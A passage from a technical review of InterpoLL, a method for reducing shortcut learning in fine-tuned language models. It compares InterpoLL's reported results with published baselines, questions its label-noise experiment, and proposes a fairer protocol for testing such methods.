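On PAWS, a model can raise its score by answering "not a paraphrase" more often. About 69% of the Quora pairs in PAWS are not paraphrases, so a model that always answered this way would score 69%, well above InterpoLL's 56.9%. (ERM's score is close to the 33% that BERT got on those pairs in the original study, so the test set is probably the same.) InterpoLL clearly stops the network from treating word overlap as proof of a paraphrase, but without separate scores for paraphrases and non-paraphrases, we can't tell how much better the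 network distinguishes the two.

### Comparison with published baselines

Some of the baseline figures match published ones and others contradict them, which affects the comparison. Amazon-WILDS and this version of CivilComments come from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of datasets in which the test data differ from the training data. *WILDS* reports Amazon results of 53.8% for ERM (standard deviation 0.8) and 53.3% for Group DRO (standard deviation 0.0), and Korakakis and colleagues list the same four numbers.

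The most likely explanation is that the figures were copied, not obtained by rerunning the methods. But the *WILDS* experiments used DistilBERT, which has half as many layers as BERT-base. If InterpoLL ran on BERT-base, as the paper reports for its main experiments, the larger network could account for some of its 1.4-point gain over ERM.

The CivilComments figures have the opposite problem. ERM scored 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst group in *WILDS*, compared with 85.2% on average and 63.5% on minority examples in the InterpoLL experiments. A different model alone is unlikely to lower the average by seven points, so the two papers probably define their test data or groups differently. InterpoLL's 73.9% therefore can't be compared directly with worst-group scores from other papers, including those in this report's earlier tables.

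This uncertainty also affects the comparison with LISA, InterpoLL's closest rival. Korakakis and colleagues ran LISA and ordinary mixup themselves.

| Method | HANS | CivilComments, minority | Amazon-WILDS | GLUE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.4% | 63.5% | 53.8% | 69.3% |
| Ordinary mixup | 69.3% | 66.9% | 52.4% | 69.4% |
| LISA | 72.2% | 70.7% | 53.9% | – |
| InterpoLL | 75.6% | 73.9% | 55.2% | 72.4% |

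Yao and colleagues had reported higher scores for LISA with the smaller DistilBERT, at 72.6% on CivilComments and 54.7% on Amazon-WILDS. Against those scores, InterpoLL's lead shrinks from 3.2 to 1.3 points on CivilComments and from 1.3 to 0.5 points on Amazon-WILDS. The CivilComments comparison is rough because the test data or groups differ. The Amazon-WILDS comparison is simpler and suggests that LISA, with its original settings, would have come closer to InterpoLL.

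### Unfamiliar datasets

GLUE-X tests a trained model on other datasets for the same task. For example, a model that learned sentiment from the film reviews in SST-2 is tested on reviews from Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart. GLUE-X does not label which examples are in the minority, so LISA cannot run on it.

InterpoLL improved on ERM by an average of 3.1 points across the six tasks, with gains ranging from 2.5 to 4.1 points. Ordinary mixup gained only 0.1 points. Three methods that need no group labels gained 0.1 to 0.6 points. One of them, Minimax, gives more weight to examples the main network finds hard.

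These results are among the best evidence for InterpoLL, since neither random blending nor extra weight on hard examples helped much. The sampling-only control is still needed, because Minimax neither uses InterpoLL's minority set nor gives minority examples the same total weight. The paper gives no standard deviations for GLUE-X. The six tasks presumably contain shortcuts of different strengths, so the similar gains could also reflect some general improvement in training.

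### A planted shortcut

In one experiment, Korakakis and colleagues created a shortcut of known strength by adding a prefix to every MNLI hypothesis. In the training set, the prefix named the correct label with probability p and a random label otherwise. If the random label is equally likely to be any of the three, the prefix is correct in a fraction p + (1 − p)/3 of the training examples. In the test set, the prefix was always random, so it carried no information about the correct label.

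| p | Prefix correct in training | ERM | InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 47% | 80.1% | 80.3% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 75.2% | 75.1% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 60.9% | 73.5% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 55.9% | 72.9% |

InterpoLL gained 12.6 and 17.0 points when the shortcut was strong but nothing when it was weak, so general regularisation cannot explain the large gains. They must depend on how the method treats examples that contradict the prefix, through blending, extra exposure or both.

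Korakakis and colleagues conclude that InterpoLL stays effective when the shortcut is less likely to be learned early, but the first two rows do not support this. At p = 0.4, both methods scored almost 10 points below ERM's usual accuracy on MNLI. The prefix apparently lowered accuracy, and InterpoLL recovered none of the loss. One possible reason is that the auxiliary model relied less on such an unreliable prefix, so its mistakes did not reliably identify the examples that contradicted the prefix.

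### Larger models

Korakakis and colleagues also compared InterpoLL with ERM on eight larger models. The last column of the table gives the average gain across five tests: HANS, PAWS, the symmetric set, and the GLUE-X tests for RTE (entailment) and MRPC (paraphrase). The BERT-base row combines results from the main experiments and GLUE-X.

| Model | Parameters | HANS, ERM → InterpoLL | PAWS, ERM → InterpoLL | Average gain |
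|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 62.4 → 75.6% | 33.8 → 56.9% | 10.9 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 73.8 → 78.2% | 42.9 → 59.4% | 6.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 74.7 → 80.1% | 45.4 → 60.5% | 6.5 |
| XLNet-large | 340 million | 75.3 → 81.6% | 47.6 → 59.7% | 6.7 |
| ELECTRA-large | 340 million | 76.2 → 81.8% | 49.3 → 61.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 350 million | 61.2 → 67.8% | 44.9 → 54.3% | 5.4 |
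| GPT-2 large | 750 million | 70.8 → 77.4% | 47.5 → 59.6% | 5.7 |
| T5-large | 770 million | 77.8 → 82.9% | 50.1 → 63.9% | 6.1 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 78.9 → 84.5% | 51.2 → 65.1% | 6.5 |

The average gain drops by almost half from BERT-base to BERT-large, but it doesn't shrink further in models up to T5-3B. InterpoLL improved every model on every test, so the gain is unlikely to be a fluke of one network. But the paper gives no standard deviations for these results and reports no competing method on the larger models, so Group DRO or plain resampling might have improved them as much.

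Using a larger model can also help on its own. BERT-large with ERM scored 73.8% on HANS, more than BERT-base with Group DRO and only 1.8 points less than BERT-base with InterpoLL. Size helped less on PAWS, where even T5-3B with ERM did worse than BERT-base with InterpoLL. None of the nine models reached the 69% they would have scored on PAWS by always answering "not a paraphrase".

### The label-noise experiment

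To test robustness to wrong labels, Korakakis and colleagues corrupted 5% of the training labels. ERM's accuracy on ordinary MNLI data fell from 84.9% to 41.8%, and the four other remedies they tested scored between 35% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. InterpoLL scored 64.8%. They present these results as evidence that InterpoLL tolerates noise far better than other methods.

A fall this large is not credible as an effect of 5% label noise. Suppose a classifier memorised every wrong label and classified each test example by copying the label of a similar training example. If 84.9% of its answers would be correct without noise, random errors in 5% of the labels would reduce this to

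0.849 × 0.95 + 0.151 × 0.025 ≈ 0.81

The second term counts the few wrong answers that the noise happens to correct. Even this crude classifier would lose only about 4 points, whereas ERM lost 43.

Independent measurements also show much smaller losses. In the closest comparison, Bhardwaj, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-base on MNLI after randomly changing a quarter or half of the labels (*Knowledge Distillation with Noisy Labels for Natural Language Understanding*). Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) flipped the labels of IMDB film reviews and AG-News articles (*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*). Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested RoBERTa on two smaller sentence-pair tasks (*Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference*). *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) extends the evidence to generative models trained on Yelp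 reviews of restaurants and businesses.

| Source | Model and task | Wrong labels | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korakakis and colleagues | BERT-base, MNLI | 5% | 84.9% | 41.8% |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | BERT-base, MNLI | 25% | 85.0% | 81.8% |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | BERT-base, MNLI | 50% | 85.0% | 76.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | BERT-base, IMDB, early stopping | 20% | 94.0% | 92.1% |
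| Zhu and colleagues | BERT-base, IMDB, trained to convergence | 20% | 94.0% | 86.3% |
| Ding and colleagues | RoBERTa, MRPC | 10% | 87.1% | 85.3% |
| *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* | GPT-2, Yelp | 20% | 91.3% | 90.7% |
| *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* | Llama-2 7B, Yelp | 20% | 94.1% | 91.6% |

In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments, BERT-base lost 3.2 points on MNLI with five times as many wrong labels. They stopped training early, which limits how much noise a network memorises, but this doesn't explain the discrepancy, because training to convergence on IMDB with 20% noise lowered accuracy by less than 8 points. On AG-News, which has four classes, accuracy fell as low as 43.8% only when 70% of the labels were wrong and training ran to convergence.

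Performance drops more on some tasks and with some kinds of noise. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments, 25% noise lowered BERT-base's score on QQP by 19 points. Zhu and colleagues also studied Hausa news headlines labelled by keyword rules, whose systematic mistakes a network can easily learn. With half of those labels wrong, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 47.0%. Even that drop is smaller than the one Korakakis and colleagues report for ERM with a tenth as much noise.

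Ding and colleagues trained BERT on only 100 correctly labelled MNLI examples per class, and it scored 41.6%. The noisy training set in the InterpoLL experiment still contained well over 300,000 correct labels.

On two-class tests, ERM trained with noise scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, with 44.3% on CivilComments and 38.1% on HANS. Randomly mislabelling 5% of the examples weakens the evidence for the right answer but does not favour the wrong one. The low scores therefore point to a fault in the experiment, such as failed training runs or far more corrupted labels than intended.

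The comparison between methods is therefore unreliable too. InterpoLL's score of 64.8% is well below what ordinary BERT-base achieved with half of its labels wrong. Noise should also harm InterpoLL in particular, since mislabelled examples tend to end up in its error set. Until someone repeats the experiment, it should not count as evidence that InterpoLL is robust to noise.

### Probing and training time

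Korakakis and colleagues claim that InterpoLL reduces the presence of shortcuts in the encoder's representations, although, as noted earlier, their probes detected shortcuts almost as accurately as after ERM. They also measured how well a probe can compress a list stating which examples contain the shortcut, given the representations. The score is

compression = bits needed without the representations / bits needed with them

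so a higher value means the shortcut is easier to extract. For a yes-or-no feature, the list takes one bit per example without the representations. A compression of 2.9 means that about 0.34 bits are enough, and 2.7 means about 0.37.

| Method | Negation | Subsequence | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.7 ± 0.3 | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 2.9 ± 0.3 |
| DFR | 2.8 ± 0.5 | 2.5 ± 0.5 | 3.0 ± 0.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 3.0 ± 0.3 | 4.1 ± 0.4 | 3.9 ± 0.2 |
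| Product of experts | 3.0 ± 0.3 | 4.1 ± 0.4 | 3.9 ± 0.2 |
| Confidence regularisation | 3.2 ± 0.6 | 4.2 ± 0.3 | 4.5 ± 0.3 |
| InterpoLL | 2.5 ± 0.2 | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 2.7 ± 0.3 |

The subsequence shortcut predicts entailment when the hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise. InterpoLL's scores differ from ERM's by at most 0.2, which is within one standard deviation. DFR keeps ERM's encoder, so its true score should equal ERM's, yet two of its three scores differ from ERM's by 0.1, which gives an idea of the noise in these measurements.

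The results do support the weaker claim that InterpoLL, unlike several older remedies, did not make shortcuts considerably easier to extract. But the rows for Just Train Twice and product of experts, which trains the main model alongside a shortcut-based one, are identical, as are their probe accuracies, down to the standard deviations. The two methods train in quite different ways, so at least one row is probably a copying error.

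InterpoLL took 5 hours to train on MNLI, which compares well with the other remedies. DFR took 4 hours, the same as ERM, while Minimax took 5 and Just Train Twice took 8. The slowest, a contrastive method called Correct-n-Contrast, took 39 hours. As noted earlier, though, 5 hours seems too short for an implementation that computes full gradients through the partners. If 80% of the training examples are in the majority, such an implementation should take about 7 hours.

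### Replication and current models

As of December 2026, InterpoLL appears to have no public code, no independent replication and no later paper that reran it, so all the evidence on it comes from one publication by one research group. The paper is also hard to reproduce because it leaves out the main training settings and doesn't explain how the researchers chose between trained models. That choice matters because tuning a method on labelled minority examples can raise its score by many points. *WILDS*, for example, provides separate validation sets so that nobody has to tune on the test data.

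Apparently no one has tested InterpoLL on current language models. The newest architecture in the experiments dates from 2020, and every model was fine-tuned for a fixed classification task. The experiments did not include models that answer from a written prompt.

Newer models can still learn shortcuts when fine-tuned. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) trained two small models on film reviews in which capitalisation predicted the sentiment. When the shortcut held for 99% of the training examples, accuracy on shortcut-free reviews was 49.0% for Llama 3.2 1B and 60.2% for Gemma 3 1B. When trained without the shortcut, the models scored 93.2% and 91.8%.

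Singh fits one probe for the label and another for the shortcut, then measures how closely their directions align. Penalising this alignment during training made the models more robust to the capitalisation and word-overlap shortcuts. The penalty helped little with a prefix naming a speaker, where the two directions were already almost perpendicular. Alignment might suit InterpoLL better than compression as a measure, since an encoder can store a shortcut clearly even if the head doesn't use it to predict the label.

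InterpoLL also needs access to a model's hidden representations during training, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide. Their customers can still change the training data, for example by resampling it. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) selects more challenging training examples. (OOD stands for "out-of-distribution", meaning test data that differ from the training data.)

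## Independent tests and how to run one

Nobody outside the original research group appears to have rerun InterpoLL, so the closest independent evidence comes from tests of ordinary mixup and LISA. Yang and colleagues ran the largest of these in 2023, comparing 20 training methods on 12 datasets: six of photographs, two of text and four from hospitals. Mixup and LISA were the only methods that blend examples. For each method, the researchers ran 16 random trials to find good settings, then three more runs with the best ones. Some of the scores in the comparison with reweighting also come from this benchmark.

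### Best-case results

In the most favourable setting, every method had group labels for the training and validation data, and the researchers picked models by their worst-group accuracy on the test set. Nobody could pick models this way in practice, so these scores show the best each method reached rather than what a user should expect.

The published averages also mix different measures. The figure for Living17, a dataset of animal photographs, is average accuracy. The figures for two of the hospital datasets, MIMICNotes and CXRMultisite, are far above the worst-group accuracies that the same paper lists elsewhere. For example, the summary lists 83.1% for ERM on MIMICNotes, but ERM's worst-group accuracy on that dataset is 18.7%. The second column below leaves out all three datasets, and the third replaces their figures with the worst-group accuracies.

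| Method | Published average | Nine consistent datasets | All 12, worst-group accuracy throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.0% | 64.7% | 50.8% |
| Ordinary mixup | 62.0% | 64.7% | 51.2% |
| LISA | 69.5% | 74.6% | 61.7% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.9% | 63.9% |
| Resampling | 69.8% | 73.8% | 62.0% |
| Reweighting | 70.8% | 74.9% | 63.5% |

Ordinary mixup does no better than ERM on average, while LISA gains 7.5 to 11 points. LISA beats Group DRO under some ways of averaging but not others, but plain reweighting beats LISA in all three columns.

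Results differ greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. LISA beat Group DRO by 10.1 points on Waterbirds but trailed it by 2.5 on CelebA. The next table gives benchmark scores for six more datasets. MetaShift contains images of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. ImageNetBG tests object recognition on swapped backgrounds, and NICO++ has objects in six contexts, such as grass and water. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert contain chest X-rays.

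| Dataset | ERM | Mixup | LISA | Group DRO | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 66.8% | 68.5% | 73.3% | 76.0% | 68.8% |
| MetaShift | 82.6% | 81.0% | 84.1% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| ImageNetBG | 81.0% | 82.4% | 76.1% | 78.2% | 81.0% |
| NICO++ | 37.6% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 37.8% | 41.9% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.9% | 68.1% | 70.4% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| CheXpert | 50.2% | 37.4% | 75.6% | 74.5% | 75.7% |

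LISA's largest gain here, 25.4 points on CheXpert, can hardly come from breaking a shortcut, because the attribute in that dataset (a patient's race and gender) has almost no association with the label, with a Cramér's V of 0.03. Balancing is the likely cause, since about 90% of the images are in one class, reweighting gained just as much, and ordinary mixup lowered accuracy. This fits Teney and colleagues' argument that much of selective mixup's benefit comes from resampling.

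In the benchmark, Yang and colleagues also calculate a Cramér's V of 0.19 for CivilComments, where Yao and colleagues reported 0.87. The two papers agree on Waterbirds and CelebA. If the lower figure is right, the correlation in CivilComments is weak, and Yao and colleagues followed their own advice after all when they used LISA's same-class rule on it.

Ordinary mixup might have done better in the benchmark with a more suitable search over α, which controls the mixing ratio. The random trials drew α from a range between 1 and 10,000, with half the draws above 100. At α = 100, nearly every ratio lies between 0.43 and 0.57. The default α of 0.2, which blends much more gently, was outside the range.

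A separate experiment by Yang and colleagues bears on whether InterpoLL could gain from a better encoder. They trained encoders and heads with or without balancing, in different combinations. On datasets dominated by a spurious correlation, balancing the head's training raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing the encoder's lowered it by 0.3. On datasets where some attributes are rare, which include MNLI, balancing the head's training made no difference, while balancing the encoder's added 1.1 points. Better encoders may therefore help somewhat on text, though the gain was small and the experiment did not include blending.

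### Results without group labels

Without group labels in training, LISA reduces to ordinary mixup. Its published average falls to 60.2% with a labelled validation set and 60.0% without one, compared with 60.5% and 59.9% for ERM. Methods that balance groups can balance classes instead, which still helps on several datasets. In the same two settings, resampling averaged 64.4% and 64.3%, and DFR averaged 67.2% and 66.2%.

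The scores for Just Train Twice are more relevant to InterpoLL, since both methods rely on an error set. On CelebA, Just Train Twice reached 66.0% with validation labels, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points over three runs. Without those labels it scored 48.3%, below ERM's 57.6%. On CivilComments it scored 51.0% without labels, against 63.2% for ERM. Han and colleagues had listed 81.1% and 67.4% for Just Train Twice on the two datasets. Relying on an error set can evidently do harm when there are no group labels for tuning. InterpoLL builds its error set without labels, but it may still need them for tuning.

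### Later papers

Two 2025 papers list LISA among their baselines but add little new evidence about it. *FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) takes its LISA and mixup scores from the benchmark's setting without any group labels, where the two methods are identical. Its 17.8-point lead over "LISA" on CelebA is therefore a lead over randomly paired mixup. The table also seems to swap ERM's scores on CelebA and Waterbirds, which makes the gain over ERM look too small on CelebA and too large on Waterbirds.

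FairDropout gives each training example a few neurons for memorising it, alongside the neurons that all examples share, and switches the memorising neurons off at test time. On CelebA, the worst group's test accuracy was about 80% with these neurons off and about 45% with them on. This supports the view that memorised exceptions don't help on new images, and that a method can improve accuracy by making memorisation less useful. It does not show that blending minority and majority representations makes memorisation less useful.

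In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) copied LISA's scores for three image datasets from the benchmark but ran LISA themselves on Colored MNIST. LISA reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.2%, Group DRO 73.1%, resampling 72.2% and ERM 30.9%, so resampling again recovered nearly all of LISA's gain over ERM. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, LISA had led Group DRO by 4.7 points on an older version of this dataset. ERM scored 0% on that version, so the shortcut is probably weaker in the newer one, and the two results are only loosely comparable.

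The same paper shows that good results can transfer poorly to another dataset. The published worst-group accuracies of PDE and ElRep, two recent methods that do not use mixing, are about 89% to 91% on Waterbirds and CelebA. When Park and colleagues ran both on MetaShift, they scored 78.1% and 72.1%, below ERM's 82.6%. Park and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have tuned these baselines less carefully, a common weakness of such comparisons.

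### How model selection changes the ranking

Papers disagree partly because researchers differ in how they choose settings and decide when to stop training. Most of the methods here were designed to be tuned on worst-group accuracy, which requires a validation set with group labels. Yang and colleagues measured how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy are lost when models are chosen by other criteria instead of by the test set.

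| Model chosen for | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments | MNLI | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | −5.0 | −0.8 | −3.2 | −1.9 | −2.4 |
| Highest average of class accuracies | −4.4 | −1.3 | −3.5 | −3.7 | −3.4 |
| Lowest validation loss | −18.1 | −12.5 | −13.1 | −6.2 | −9.8 |
| Highest overall accuracy | −18.6 | −7.2 | −13.7 | −3.7 | −10.2 |

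Choosing models by overall accuracy lowers accuracy on minority examples by more than the gap between most pairs of methods. A method tuned with group labels can therefore beat a better method tuned without them. Korakakis and colleagues do not explain how they chose their models, so the choice could also affect InterpoLL's lead.

Worst-class accuracy needs no group labels and did well on this benchmark, but it can fail badly. If the validation set were as skewed as the Waterbirds training set, a model that looks only at the background would get 95% of each class right. Worst-class accuracy would favour it over a model with 90% accuracy in all four groups. It probably did well on Waterbirds because the validation set splits each class evenly between backgrounds.

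Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested methods under harsher conditions, with few images and a very strong shortcut that was also present in the validation set. They compared Group DRO and DFR with three methods that use explanations of a network's decisions to correct it, but they did not test a mixing method. Bender had helped develop the most consistent method in the study, so its success is not independent evidence. They also conclude that too few minority examples in the validation set make tuning and model selection unreliable. This problem would affect any method that needs tuning, including InterpoLL.

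The choice of pretrained network also changes results. With ERM, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 26.5% to 82.7% across the 11 pretrained image encoders that Yang and colleagues tried without group labels. On CivilComments, BERT-base scored 65.6% and the smaller DistilBERT 51.8%. This gap makes it more concerning that some of InterpoLL's baselines on Amazon-WILDS appear to come from DistilBERT.

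### Sampling error

Small test groups limit how precisely anyone can compare methods. If a model classifies a share p of a group correctly and the test set has n examples from that group, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on land, and the validation set has 133. At 88% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points for the test group and 2.8 for the validation group. A validation set made from a fifth of the training set would have only about 11 waterbirds on land, with a standard error of almost 10 points.

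Papers usually report the standard deviation between training runs, which doesn't include this error because every run uses the same test images. On Waterbirds in the benchmark, LISA led reweighting by 1.8 points, and each method's standard deviation between runs was 0.6 or 0.7. The lead is more than twice either standard deviation, but it amounts to only about 12 test images if waterbirds on land were the worst group for both methods.

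Comparing the two methods image by image is more precise than comparing their totals. Only images that one method classifies correctly and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose two models disagree on 50 of the 642 images, with the first right on 31 and the second on 19. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so the lead would be weak evidence on its own. More training runs would show whether the lead depends on the random seed, but reducing the sampling error would require more test images.

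The same error makes tuning less reliable. If 16 settings all had a true accuracy of 88% on the validation group of 133 images, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 93% by luck alone. The errors actually overlap because all the settings are judged on the same images, so the inflation is smaller. But the top setting's validation score is still too high, and that setting may be no better than the rest.

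Worst-group accuracy is biased in the other direction because it is a minimum. If a model's true accuracy is 88% on each of two groups of 642 images, the lower of the two measured scores will average about 87.3%. A model with one clearly weakest group isn't penalized this way, so the measure slightly disadvantages methods that even out accuracy across groups.

### A test protocol

A fair test of InterpoLL, or any method like it, starts with baselines that separate the possible causes of a gain.

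| Training method | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| ERM | Shows how much the shortcut harms an ordinary model |
| Reweighting or resampling with the same error set | Shows whether a simpler use of the same information is enough |
| Ordinary mixup | Measures the benefit of blending random pairs |
| InterpoLL with a random error set of equal size | Measures the gain that does not depend on finding minority examples |
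| Sampling-only control | Separates blending from extra exposure to minority examples |
| DFR on the ERM and InterpoLL encoders | Shows whether blending improved the encoder |

The random error set should be the same size as the real one within each class. Otherwise the two versions would also differ in how often they repeat each partner. DFR needs a held-out set with group labels, so anyone without one would have to leave DFR out.

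All methods should start from the same pretrained network and get the same number of tuning trials. The range of settings tried also matters, as the benchmark's search for mixup shows. Including each method's published settings among its trials is a reasonable safeguard. For methods with an auxiliary model, that model's training time should also be tuned.

The tester should also decide in advance which group labels methods may use. Methods tuned with group labels on the validation set should be compared separately from those tuned without them, even if none use group labels in training. Reporting both cases is useful because the difference shows how much a method depends on labels that a user may not have. The tester should not use the test set for tuning in either case.

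Three runs per method are common but give a poor estimate of how much results vary. Five to ten would be better, with the same seeds and data splits for every method so that the runs can be compared in pairs. Seven training methods, each with 16 tuning trials and ten final runs, would require 182 runs. Korakakis and colleagues report four to five hours for a run on MNLI, so the full set would take roughly 700 to 900 hours of computing. Someone with less computing time could first compare all the methods on a smaller dataset, then run only InterpoLL and the sampling-only control on MNLI.

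Results should include the accuracy and size of every group, because the worst group can change from one method to another. For PAWS, this means scoring paraphrases and non-paraphrases separately. Precision, the share of a class's predictions that are correct, is also worth reporting. On CelebA, LISA raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% with ERM to 86.5%, but the lower of the two classes' precision scores fell from 76.4% to 65.1%. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off across methods. It would matter in medical screening, for example, where low precision means many false alarms.

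LISA can improve or worsen calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On MetaShift, the average gap between the two was 6.3 points with ERM and 25.4 with LISA. On Waterbirds, LISA reduced the gap from 12.9 points to 5.4.

A tester should keep at least one shortcut out of tuning. On MNLI, a tester could choose settings using groups based on negation and keep HANS for the final evaluation. A planted shortcut, like the prefix in the InterpoLL experiments, offers more control because the tester can vary its strength. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues considers only one kind of attribute per dataset, a limitation they acknowledge. They cite earlier work in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on another.

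### Signs of failure

Several patterns in the results point to a particular problem. The explanations below are the most likely ones, but each needs checking.

| Sign | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The sampling-only control does as well as InterpoLL | The gain comes from showing minority examples more often | Use resampling, which is simpler |
| A random error set does as well as the inferred one | The split is poor, or blending acts as general regularisation | Inspect a sample of the error set by hand |
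| Minority accuracy is near 100% in training but low in testing | The network has memorised the exceptions | Stop earlier, or blend at an earlier layer |
| A former majority group becomes the worst group | The method gives minority examples too much weight | Lower the mixing ratio |
| Minority accuracy rises but precision falls sharply | The model has started to favour one class | Compare how often it predicts each class |
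| Worst-group accuracy is much higher in validation than in testing | Tuning has fitted the noise in a small validation group | Count the group's examples and try fewer settings |
| Scores vary by ten points or more between runs | Training or model selection is unstable | Compare the error sets and stopping times across runs |
| The gain disappears on the held-out shortcut | The method corrected only the shortcut used for tuning | Test whether the error set contradicts the new shortcut |
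| ERM scores far below published results | The baseline is undertrained, or the data are faulty | Reproduce a known ERM result before comparing methods |

The last check should come first, since every reported gain is measured against ERM. It would probably have revealed the problem in InterpoLL's label-noise experiment.
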